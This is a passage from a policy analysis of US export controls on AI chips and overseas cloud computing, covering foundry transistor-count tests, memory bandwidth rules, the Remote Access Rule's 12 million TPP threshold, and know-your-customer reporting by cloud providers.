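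| Year of export | Transistors must be below, with high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion (no separate figure) |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

A designer therefore gains nothing before 2027 by leaving out high-bandwidth memory. The dip in 2028 looks like a drafting error, and the rule contained others. One paragraph, as printed, applies the presumption to chips *below* 30 billion transistors, although the preamble makes clear that it should apply to those above. A month later, a correction in the Federal Register (2025) fixed the licence table, which had covered all of entry 3A090 except the chips the rule addressed.

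With a performance threshold alone, a foundry that does not know a chip's speed may ship it unless it has "knowledge" of a violation, which in US export law includes awareness that one is highly probable. The foundry therefore has little reason to ask questions that might stop the sale. Under the presumption, a foundry that is unsure may not ship the chip until someone with a reputation to lose has vouched for it.

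Sophgo's order shows how the old and new rules differ. A Chinese designer can be neither approved nor authorised, so only a low enough transistor count could have removed the need for a licence. If the die was about as densely packed as Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on a similar process, it had some 44 billion transistors. That is under the old warning line of 50 billion but well over the new limit of 30 billion, so TSMC would have needed a licence whatever Sophgo claimed about the chip.

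### Counting transistors

The rule lets a foundry estimate the count without looking at the design:

approximated transistor count = transistors per mm² that the process can achieve × die area in mm²

The counts for all the advanced logic dies in a package are then added. TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit about 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a single die below about 330 mm² passes. The estimate is too high because real designs leave gaps. For the 826 mm² A100, it gives 75 billion transistors, but the true number is 54 billion. In a borderline case, the foundry or packager may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

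A transistor count is a rough guide to what a chip can do. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop processor, has 37 billion transistors and would fail the test if Apple were not an approved designer. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have about 20 billion and pass, even though its performance density puts it on the control list. The attestation does not take such a chip off the list, and a foundry that knew its speed would still need a licence. But foundries often do not know a chip's speed, which is why the rule exists. The test can therefore wrongly reassure a foundry about a small, specialised AI chip from an unfamiliar customer.

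### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with 33 approved designers, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, and 24 approved packagers, including TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. A committee of several government agencies reviews new applicants' compliance records and their ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and companies from restricted countries cannot apply.

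Authorised status was meant as an interim arrangement for other designers in friendly countries. It is open to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies, provided that neither they nor their ultimate parent is based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. In return, the foundry reports on them to BIS every quarter. Each report names the designer and lists the product name and quantity of every 3A090.a chip sold to it, including chips only presumed to be 3A090.a.

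The foundry must also attach a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether its order is too large for a company of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. Bureau of Industry and Security officials put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are far more designers and packagers. A shell company with a decent website and a plausible order could still answer "no" to every question, so the form is more likely to catch careless evaders than those who plan ahead.

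Under the original deadline, a designer would have had to apply for approval to remain authorised after April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. After the new deadline, authorised status ends 180 days after a designer applies. The text makes no exception for pending applications, so a designer could lose its status because officials are slow to decide.

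### Who the Remote Access Rule shuts out

The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 left designers who are neither approved nor authorised with fewer ways to rebut the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes affected depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the change as applying to designers in destinations that need a licence. A low transistor count may no longer be enough for these designers to rebut the presumption.

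Designers headquartered in Israel cannot become authorised because the country belongs to neither of the two country groups, despite its large chip-design industry and close ties to Washington. In *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for these designers unless they already hold approved status, and none of the 33 companies on the original list has its headquarters in Israel. The country test dates from 2025, but at that time an Israeli firm with a small chip could rely on a packager's transistor count instead. The test also excludes designers headquartered in Singapore and Malaysia.

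These companies can still apply for approval or a licence. They may also ask BIS for a change, since it is taking comments until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### What it costs honest designers

The presumption is based on the manufacturing process, so it also catches phone, car and camera chips that nobody would use to train a large model. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors or, if necessary, only those without high-bandwidth memory. That seems a sensible tradeoff, because such chips would be very hard to make useful for advanced AI, and clearing them one by one takes attention that foundries could give to larger dies.

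The association also wanted relief for prototypes. Several designers often share a wafer to split the cost of a trial run, with a few hundred dies for each design. As a fallback, the association proposed an exemption from the approved-packager requirement for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user. That exemption could be large, because 600 dies as fast as the H100 would have an aggregate TPP of about 9.5 million, not far below the 12 million at which the Remote Access Rule's data-centre control begins. An exemption for prototypes would be safer with a transistor limit, which the association offered as another option.

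Its strongest objection is that the attestation comes too early. When an outside packager does the work, the foundry needs that packager's attestation before it ships the wafer, so the packager can attest only to the package it plans to make. The central problem in the Huawei case was that a customer made something different from what it said it would make. An attestation after packaging would be more reliable, but by then the die has left the foundry.

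BIS expected the 2025 rule to produce 375 extra licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours in total. That is under 14 minutes per submission, which looks optimistic for a form with 21 questions and explanations. Large designers on the approved list avoid most of this. A start-up has to find a willing foundry while waiting for a government committee, and the delay probably hurts it more than the paperwork does.

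### High-bandwidth memory as a listed item

Until late 2024 the hardware controls concentrated on processors, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Paragraph 3A090.c, which came in with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), tests the memory by a single ratio:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the package or stack in mm²

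The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm². A stack of HBM2E, a type that Huawei has used, delivers about 460 GB/s from roughly 110 mm², a density of about 4.2. An ordinary graphics-memory chip delivers about 64 GB/s from 168 mm², or 0.4. Few products are likely to be near the threshold because the gap between the two kinds of memory is so wide, and a stack redesigned to fall below it would lose about half its speed.

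Sales to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, need a licence. The entry excludes memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that suppliers had exploited this exclusion by attaching the memory to a cheap processor with weak solder, so that the Chinese buyer could remove the memory. This workaround relied on the test of the package's main function, not on the ratio.

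### Two gates and a Chinese way round

Logic dies and high-bandwidth memory are easier to measure than finished chips. The foundry controls the process and can measure the die, and memory makers publish their products' bandwidth. Suppliers can also withhold either one, as TSMC did when it stopped shipping to Sophgo. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

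Diversion is hard to detect once dies or memory have left the plant. Two million dies reached Huawei before an outsider opened a processor and noticed. Foundries and memory makers also cannot tell who will rent the finished chip's computing power, because a foundry deals with a designer and perhaps a packager, and a memory maker may sell through a distributor. Checks at these plants can therefore keep a restricted designer from getting its chips made, but they cannot replace checks on cloud customers.

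The supply test is getting harder to pass because China has its own foundries. SMIC, the largest, makes Huawei's processors on a 7-nanometre-class process without EUV machines, and it will not send attestations about its customers to BIS. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, the two million TSMC dies were worth at least five years of production, so TSMC's checks still mattered a great deal. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. If SMIC can deliver that many, a Chinese designer refused by TSMC can still have AI chips made, though they will be somewhat slower and less efficient.

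Checks on high-bandwidth memory may remain effective longer, since SMIC's dies still need it and Chinese production started further behind. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next processors would use its own high-bandwidth memory, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT is also developing it. Once Huawei and CXMT can make enough, a Chinese company could design, build and package an AI processor without dealing with any supplier that reports to BIS.

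## Capacity thresholds for data centres

Foundries and packagers do their checks before a chip is installed. A data-centre threshold applies later, to the combined speed of the hundreds or thousands of chips that an operator has connected. The United States has written two such thresholds. The first, from 2023, was meant to make the owners of very large clusters report them. The second, in the Remote Access Rule of November 2026, requires a licence when an overseas data centre supplies companies from restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power.

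### The reporting line of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A separate threshold covered training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

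The reporting threshold for clusters is well matched to the main threshold for models. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, needs a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, it needs about a month, so any company able to reach the model threshold sooner at that rate would already have had to report its cluster.

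In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports. A US company would have had to notify BIS if it crossed either of the main thresholds or planned to do so within six months, and then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre and excluded sparse arithmetic. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the main thresholds.

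Neither text said how long the numbers in each operation had to be. The number of chips needed to reach the line depends on it:

| Precision | H100s needed for 10^20 operations per second | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,400 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,200 |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 11,100 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s would therefore have been well under the threshold at 16-bit precision and well over it at 8-bit. The phrase "for AI training" did little to settle which precision applied, since some developers train at 16 bits and others mostly at 8. BIS could have avoided the problem by using its existing measure, aggregate TPP. With a threshold of 1.6 billion TPP, the limit would have been about 101,000 H100s regardless of precision.

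The point was never argued, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and BIS did not issue a final rule.

### Renting what one may not buy

Meanwhile Chinese companies had found that they could also use American chips by renting computing power abroad. BIS's rule of October 2023 required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but was unclear on whether that covered a chip in Malaysia whose computing power a Chinese company rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then joined lists of the top ten importers of AI chips, as operators there built data centres to serve customers in China. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting appeared to be lawful, which reduced the need to smuggle.

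Earlier BIS guidance supported the operators' view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance, which placed providing computing capacity outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule departs from that guidance, and BIS's authority to make that change is disputed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.

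### Twelve million aggregate TPP

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers listed chips knowing that they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies. Bureau of Industry and Security officials decide each application case by case.

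The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold of 12 million. At eight chips per server, that takes 95 servers. The Vanguard USA repeats a rounder figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes about 333 chips to reach the threshold.

A customer with 758 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform about 3 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take just over a year, and training one with 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. Training at 8-bit precision might halve those times. A customer at this threshold would therefore have far less computing capacity than the largest training runs need.

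The customer could still train or run a large model on 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 758 chips would supply in about five months. The 758 H100s also have roughly 60 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough to hold forty copies of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, and leave a third of the memory free for working data. According to its preamble, the rule is meant to prevent both training and running advanced models, but 758 H100s are a useful amount of capacity for running them.

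Only some chips count towards the total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists the chips in entry 3A090, apart from high-bandwidth memory, the computers in entry 4A090, and related items elsewhere on the control list. WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the sum for the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. If so, ten thousand RTX 4090 D gaming cards, with a combined TPP of about 47 million, would add nothing to the total, because the card falls just outside the chip entry. American chips still count when they are built into a foreign server. Re-exporters can normally use an allowance for small amounts of US content in foreign goods, but not if they know of a restricted data-centre use.

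The control also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. Selling a chip to an operator in Virginia is not an export, and the export regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a *foreign* country. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia would not set off this trigger, but the same rental in Frankfurt would. WilmerHale finds no exception for overseas data centres that US companies run.

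As the law firms describe it, the threshold also has no time period. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a single day is therefore over the threshold with 24,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 750 all year stays under it with about 6.6 million. BIS could fix this by adding a limit on chip-hours per quarter, which cloud companies could calculate from their billing records.

### One customer or all of them

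Does the operator of a data centre in Johor need a licence if it rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies? Each company would have access to about 3.2 million TPP, for a combined 15.8 million.

The rule's text does not settle whether operators must add together the computing power they supply to separate customers. The preamble describes the control as covering computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. This suggests counting each customer separately, but it is weak evidence because legal drafters routinely use the singular to include the plural. The preamble's discussion of later changes of use refers to "companies", which suggests adding them together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule does not clearly resolve the question, but still tells companies to find a way to measure aggregate TPP across their whole customer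 base. Morrison Foerster calls the counting method a key issue for public comments.

Until BIS says whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined, a cautious operator will add up the chips rented by all its restricted-country customers, because that makes it least likely to break the law. Combined counting also makes evasion harder. If each customer had its own allowance, a Chinese developer could set up ten companies and rent 750 chips through each. But combined counting also covers harmless customers, such as forty small Chinese firms that rent 20 chips each. Together they rent 800, though none of them could train a large model on its share.

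A better rule would count all companies with the same ultimate parent as one. BIS uses the ultimate parent to decide whether a company is restricted, so the operator must already identify it. Companies that hide their parent would still be a problem, as they are under either of the other readings.

None of these methods adds up what one customer rents from different operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of five cloud companies, staying below the threshold at every one. It would then have 3,750 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 59 million. Training one model across the five providers would be awkward because the sites would have to exchange data over ordinary long-distance links, but running copies of a finished model on them is quite easy. Only an authority that received reports from all five could notice the total, and the rule does not require operators to report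 customers below the threshold.

### Linked data centres

The count extends across sites that work together. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, "linked data centres" are facilities connected by physical or digital networks that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If three linked sites each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company, one site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, two supply 9.5 million, and all three supply 14.2 million, so only the three together cross the threshold. Without this provision, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 750 chips in each of several buildings on one campus.

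The Biden order instead counted only machines in the same data centre and set a minimum network speed. That was easier to apply, but developers were already training models across several data centres, as Google reported in 2023 for its largest Gemini model.

As the firms summarise it, the new rule's definition has no minimum speed, so it could cover most large cloud platforms, which copy customers' files between regions and move work from busy sites to idle ones. A broad reading would count all of a cloud company's overseas sites as one data centre, while a narrow reading would do so only if the sites could work on the same job at once. Data centres in Brazil and Thailand, for example, might replicate each other's backups but be of little use for a joint training run.

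Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. This could make counting simpler, since the operator would know exactly which chips those customers can use. It could also let an operator stay under the threshold by dividing its Chinese business among deliberately disconnected sites. The customer might then reconnect those sites over the internet with its own software. BIS also needs to clarify whether that would make them "linked".

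### Chips that change use without moving

A data centre's customers change much more often than its chips do, so a check at the time of export would soon be out of date. BIS deals with this by treating a change from a permitted to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, even though the chip does not move.

An operator in Frankfurt might buy 2,000 H100s for European customers. Six months later, one customer leaves and a Chinese company wants to rent 800 of the chips. The operator must have a licence before it gives the company access, even if the original export was lawful, or if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. According to National Law Review, a supplier shipping without a licence must also tell the recipient in advance that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorisation.

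BIS therefore relies on the exporter to judge what the data centre is likely to do and on the operator to monitor its activity. The operator has better information, but it loses rent if it refuses a customer.

Operators that were already serving restricted-country companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that filing an application is not enough. The government's ordinary timetable for deciding an application is also up to 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision at the deadline.

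The provision covers data centres that supply a "significant volume" of computing power, but the rule does not define the phrase. Jones Day interprets it as anything above 12 million aggregate TPP in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the same. That is the most sensible reading, since a lower threshold would make it harder to keep an existing customer than to accept a new one.

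The penalty for missing the deadline is even vaguer. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. If the chips arrived years ago and nothing has changed since, it is unclear which export or transfer the licence would cover. In practice, the threat is that BIS will stop the operator from buying more chips. A growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation will take that seriously, but the owner of a few ageing racks with no plans to expand may not.

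Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared may continue under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators do not need a licence for computing power provided only for "commercial recommender systems", which shops use to suggest products and video apps use to choose the next clip. The exemption matters to Chinese retailers and social media companies with large foreign audiences, which need computing power close to their users. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security reason that such systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

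According to Holland & Knight, the definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. WilmerHale adds that a system that generates new content does not qualify. A supplier using the exemption does not need a licence but must file an online report with BIS.

The two firms describe the exemption's scope slightly differently, which could affect whether an operator needs a licence. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 800 H100s in Singapore, using 700 to recommend products and 100 to run a shopping assistant that writes answers. Holland & Knight describes the exemption as covering *computing power* provided exclusively for recommender systems. On that reading, the 700 chips would not count towards the threshold, and the remaining 100 would be far below it. WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when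 the *data centre* provides computing power only for a recommender system. On that reading, all 800 chips would count because of the assistant, and the operator would need a licence.

The exemption also depends on which kind of program the chips run, and neither the data sheet nor the invoice shows this. A recommender system can run on the same H100s as a language model, and a customer can switch from one to the other overnight. The two kinds of program are also becoming harder to tell apart, because developers now build recommenders with methods borrowed from language models. An app might use a model to write a short summary of each product it suggests. Most people would still call this a recommender, but it probably falls outside the definition because it generates content.

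An operator could keep the exemption workable by giving recommender customers their own group of chips and loading only approved software onto it. That would be a large change for a business that normally rents out bare machines and lets customers choose what to run.

### Five countries where a report can replace a licence

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil has no capacity threshold. BIS considers diversion unusually likely in these countries, so it requires a licence for listed chips sent to or within them, whatever their use. In principle, a Malaysian university needs a licence for a single H100. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

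Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, get lighter treatment in the five countries. Their suppliers do not need a licence if they send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a monthly report with detailed product information. BIS publishes instructions for these reports on its website and warns that they may change.

If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each order 5,000 H100s for neighbouring data centres in Johor, the American company's supplier can ship the chips and report them afterwards, while the Malaysian company's supplier must first obtain a licence, which may be refused. Once the chips are running, both operators are subject to the same 12 million limit on what they supply to restricted-country companies. The exclusion removes the licence requirement for the American company's delivery but doesn't give it more freedom to choose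 its customers.

A report is weaker than a licence because BIS cannot refuse the shipment, but it is still useful. BIS can add up the monthly figures to estimate how many chips each American company has received in each of the five countries, and then ask about any site with plenty of spare capacity and few obvious customers. The reports do not list who rents the chips, so they cannot show directly that a customer has crossed the threshold.

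No comparable federal duty exists in the United States. The plan to make American companies report their largest clusters ended when the Biden order was revoked. A supplier must now tell BIS about a server it ships to an American company in Jakarta, but a company operating a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Texas has no such duty.

The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shares those figures with the United States, BIS could compare them with suppliers' reports and look for chips that appear in only one set.

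### The 50% test and the 49% cap

In the Remote Access Rule, BIS also says that chips were always "for" a Chinese company under the 2023 rule if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. BIS defines "primary" as using more than 50% of total compute. It tells suppliers who read the 2023 rule more narrowly and shipped chips without a licence to report themselves.

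In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had already reminded exporters that chips for restricted-country companies still needed a licence anywhere in the world, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster nevertheless calls BIS's statements about earlier data-centre deals contestable. Many operators had relied on older guidance about cloud services, which did not mention a 50% limit.

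The 50% test measures a share of a data centre, while the new control measures an amount of computing power. A site can fail either one and pass the other:

| H100s at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | Share | Over 50%? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 75% | Yes | No |
| 1,500 | 735 | 49% | No | No |
| 3,000 | 1,470 | 49% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | Yes | Yes |

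The share test is useful for small sites that mainly serve one Chinese customer, but it is a poor guide to risk at large sites, because 49% of a very large data centre is a lot of computing power.

A threshold based on a user's share of a site's total compute also has counting problems. Three unrelated Chinese companies could each use 30% of a site, or 90% together, without any of them being its primary user. "Total compute" could also mean either the chips installed or the hours that customers use. If a site has 1,000 chips, of which a Chinese company uses 400, others use 300 and the rest are idle, the company has 40% of the capacity but 57% of the use.

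The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. A press report of private instructions is weaker evidence than a published rule, and a supplier should not treat the figure as a legal safe harbour. Keeping to 49% would not by itself satisfy either test, though a company might choose that figure because it is just below the 50% line.

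A 49% cap on new business doesn't limit a customer to 49% of total compute. If an operator already rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, then adds another 1,000 and rents 490 of those to the same company, it has kept to the cap, but the company uses 1,090 of the 2,000 chips, or about 55%. Even if the cap applied to all chips, a single Chinese customer's 49% share would stay under 12 million TPP only at a site with fewer than about 1,550 H100s. At a larger site, the operator would need a licence before the customer reached 49%.

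### Holding a line at one megawatt

The threshold is so low that an outsider would have trouble telling when someone crosses it. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt at most, before cooling, and would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. The 101,000 H100s needed to reach the Biden order's threshold would draw about 130 megawatts. Satellite pictures and electricity records can help find a cluster that large, but they cannot show that a tenant in one hall has gone from 700 chips to 800.

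How an inspector measures capacity depends on which capacity the rule counts. An inspector can find a site's total TPP by counting the chips and looking up their data sheets. The Remote Access Rule instead counts the capacity available to certain customers, which can change by the hour as they start and stop machines. The evidence for that is in the operator's software and billing records. These are probably quite good evidence, since the operator uses them to charge customers, but an inspector would have to get them from the company being inspected.

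Suppliers can withdraw cloud access, which is one advantage it has over chips and dies. TSMC could not recover the dies that reached Huawei. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, and the customer then loses all future use of the chips, though it keeps any model it has already trained and copied. Late discovery therefore does less damage than it does at the foundry, provided the operator is willing to act on it.

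The low threshold covers so many operators that BIS cannot count on all of them to cooperate. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal, but reaching the low threshold takes only 758 H100s, which cost about $19 million at $25,000 each. Telephone companies, property developers and many small cloud firms can afford that. A customer refused by one operator can try another. Nvidia and the few large server makers supply most of these operators, so BIS can put pressure on them through their suppliers, which works better before the chips are sold than after.

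An operator knows its direct customers but may know very little about their clients. The preamble extends "for an entity" to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them or provides models to it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Thailand and sells access to its chatbot in twenty countries, and one of its buyers is a retailer in Shanghai. The operator sees steady use by a Singaporean account and has no easy way to learn about the retailer. Even if it did, it would have to decide whether to count all 2,000 chips or only the few that process the retailer's queries.

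## What cloud providers can report about customers and training runs

Cloud companies charge by the chip and by the hour, so they keep careful records of how much computing power each customer uses. Governments could use those records to find out who is training large models. Most proposals for cloud reporting borrow from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, which require banks to establish who a client is, watch the account and tell the authorities about suspicious payments.

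### What the provider sees

If a start-up rents 4,000 H100s for 60 days, the cloud provider knows which chips the customer ordered and what kind of network connects them. It also knows how long the machines ran, who paid, and which internet addresses the engineers logged in from. It usually has readings of power use and network traffic too, because it needs them to keep the machines running.

A cloud provider normally does not see the customer's code. Many customers rent bare machines and install their own software. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts the customer's data so that the provider's staff cannot read it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) conclude that a provider can ask what the chips are for but may find the answer hard to verify. The provider also does not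 see its customer's own customers, so if a start-up sublets half the chips it rents, the provider's records still show one account.

A customer's pattern of use gives some clues to its purpose. Training a large model keeps thousands of closely linked chips busy day and night for weeks, while chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, with a load that rises and falls with the time of day. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the type of cluster, its network and the hours used, since the provider has all of these from the order. These clues have become less reliable now that reinforcement learning is a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work consists of running the model, which looks like ordinary use from outside.

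### From chip-hours to training FLOP

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from the bill:

training FLOP ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × share of peak speed achieved

The start-up's 4,000 H100s running for 60 days make 5.76 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% of full speed, that gives about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the provider has to guess the last term in the formula, and often the precision too:

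| Assumption about the same bill | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak, half the hours spent on experiments | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit at 30% | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit at 40% | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 16-bit at 50% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit at 40% | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is about five times the lowest, and the EU threshold lies between them.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test how well a cloud provider could estimate training compute from chip-hours. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb allows six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider with only the bill for 2.8 million H800-hours, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, would have estimated 4.0 × 10^24, about 20% too high. DeepSeek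 actually did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits. A provider that knew this and assumed 40% of the chip's higher 8-bit peak would have made a worse estimate of 8.0 × 10^24, well over twice the right figure.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let developers use the same calculation if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Developers can reach that accuracy because they have logs of how fast their chips actually ran, but a cloud provider without those logs usually can't.

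The chip-hours on a customer's bill set an upper limit on its computation, since no chip runs faster than its peak speed. A customer with fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours at one provider cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP there, even with 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. A government could therefore set its reporting threshold in chip-hours, which providers can count exactly, and catch every run of that size on H100s at a single provider. But it would also receive many unnecessary reports. A company that keeps 650 H100s busy for three months reaches 1.4 million hours, even if it is only running a chatbot.

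### Customer checks above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require checks only on customers that use a very large amount of computing power. They would set the first threshold at the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the strongest models. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so any customer that reached the threshold could afford to complete the paperwork. Officials and industry would review the threshold regularly.

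The provider would keep a running total for each customer and start the checks before the customer crossed the threshold. It would identify where the company is registered, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it. It would also ask for a general description of the project and the names of any companies subletting the chips. The provider would not report most customers above the threshold to the government, only those that matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because they were on a US blacklist, would not explain their funding or wanted far more computing power than leading models normally need.

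Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. A provider can see how much such a customer uses and cut it off at any time, but a chip sold to China can't be controlled this way. They also expected a ban to push Chinese companies towards suppliers that the United States could not monitor. That argument is weaker now that a customer can do a good deal with a few hundred chips, but it is still a reason not to refuse every small account.

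The weak point of a reporting threshold is that a developer could stay below it by dividing its work among accounts or cloud companies. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by making several smaller deposits. A cloud provider can check whether several of its accounts belong to one customer, but antitrust law may restrict what it can learn from competitors about that customer's accounts with them. Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on this.

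Banking also shows that a reporting duty does little without penalties. Regulators barely enforced the American bank-reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Reporting on only a handful of very large cloud customers would cost far less, but the cost would grow quickly as the threshold fell.

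*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan et al., 2024) describes a broader role for cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, with four jobs: securing the systems on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Record-keeping requires little that providers don't already do. Verification is much harder for the reasons above, and enforcement requires providers to give up revenue.

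Reporting by outside cloud providers does not cover companies that train on chips in their own data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI largely do. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep the same records about their internal use, in which case they would be reporting on themselves.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The first US attempt to impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules on cloud providers began as a measure against hackers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace it to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on foreign training runs, and the Commerce Department combined the two requirements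 in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

The identity checks had no size threshold. An American company that rented out computing power, storage or networks would have had to verify every foreign customer before opening an account, even for a free trial. It would have collected the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and identified anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer. It would have kept these records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Each year, it would have certified its programme to the Department and stated how many foreign customers it had failed to verify. American customers whose beneficial owners were all American would have been exempt.

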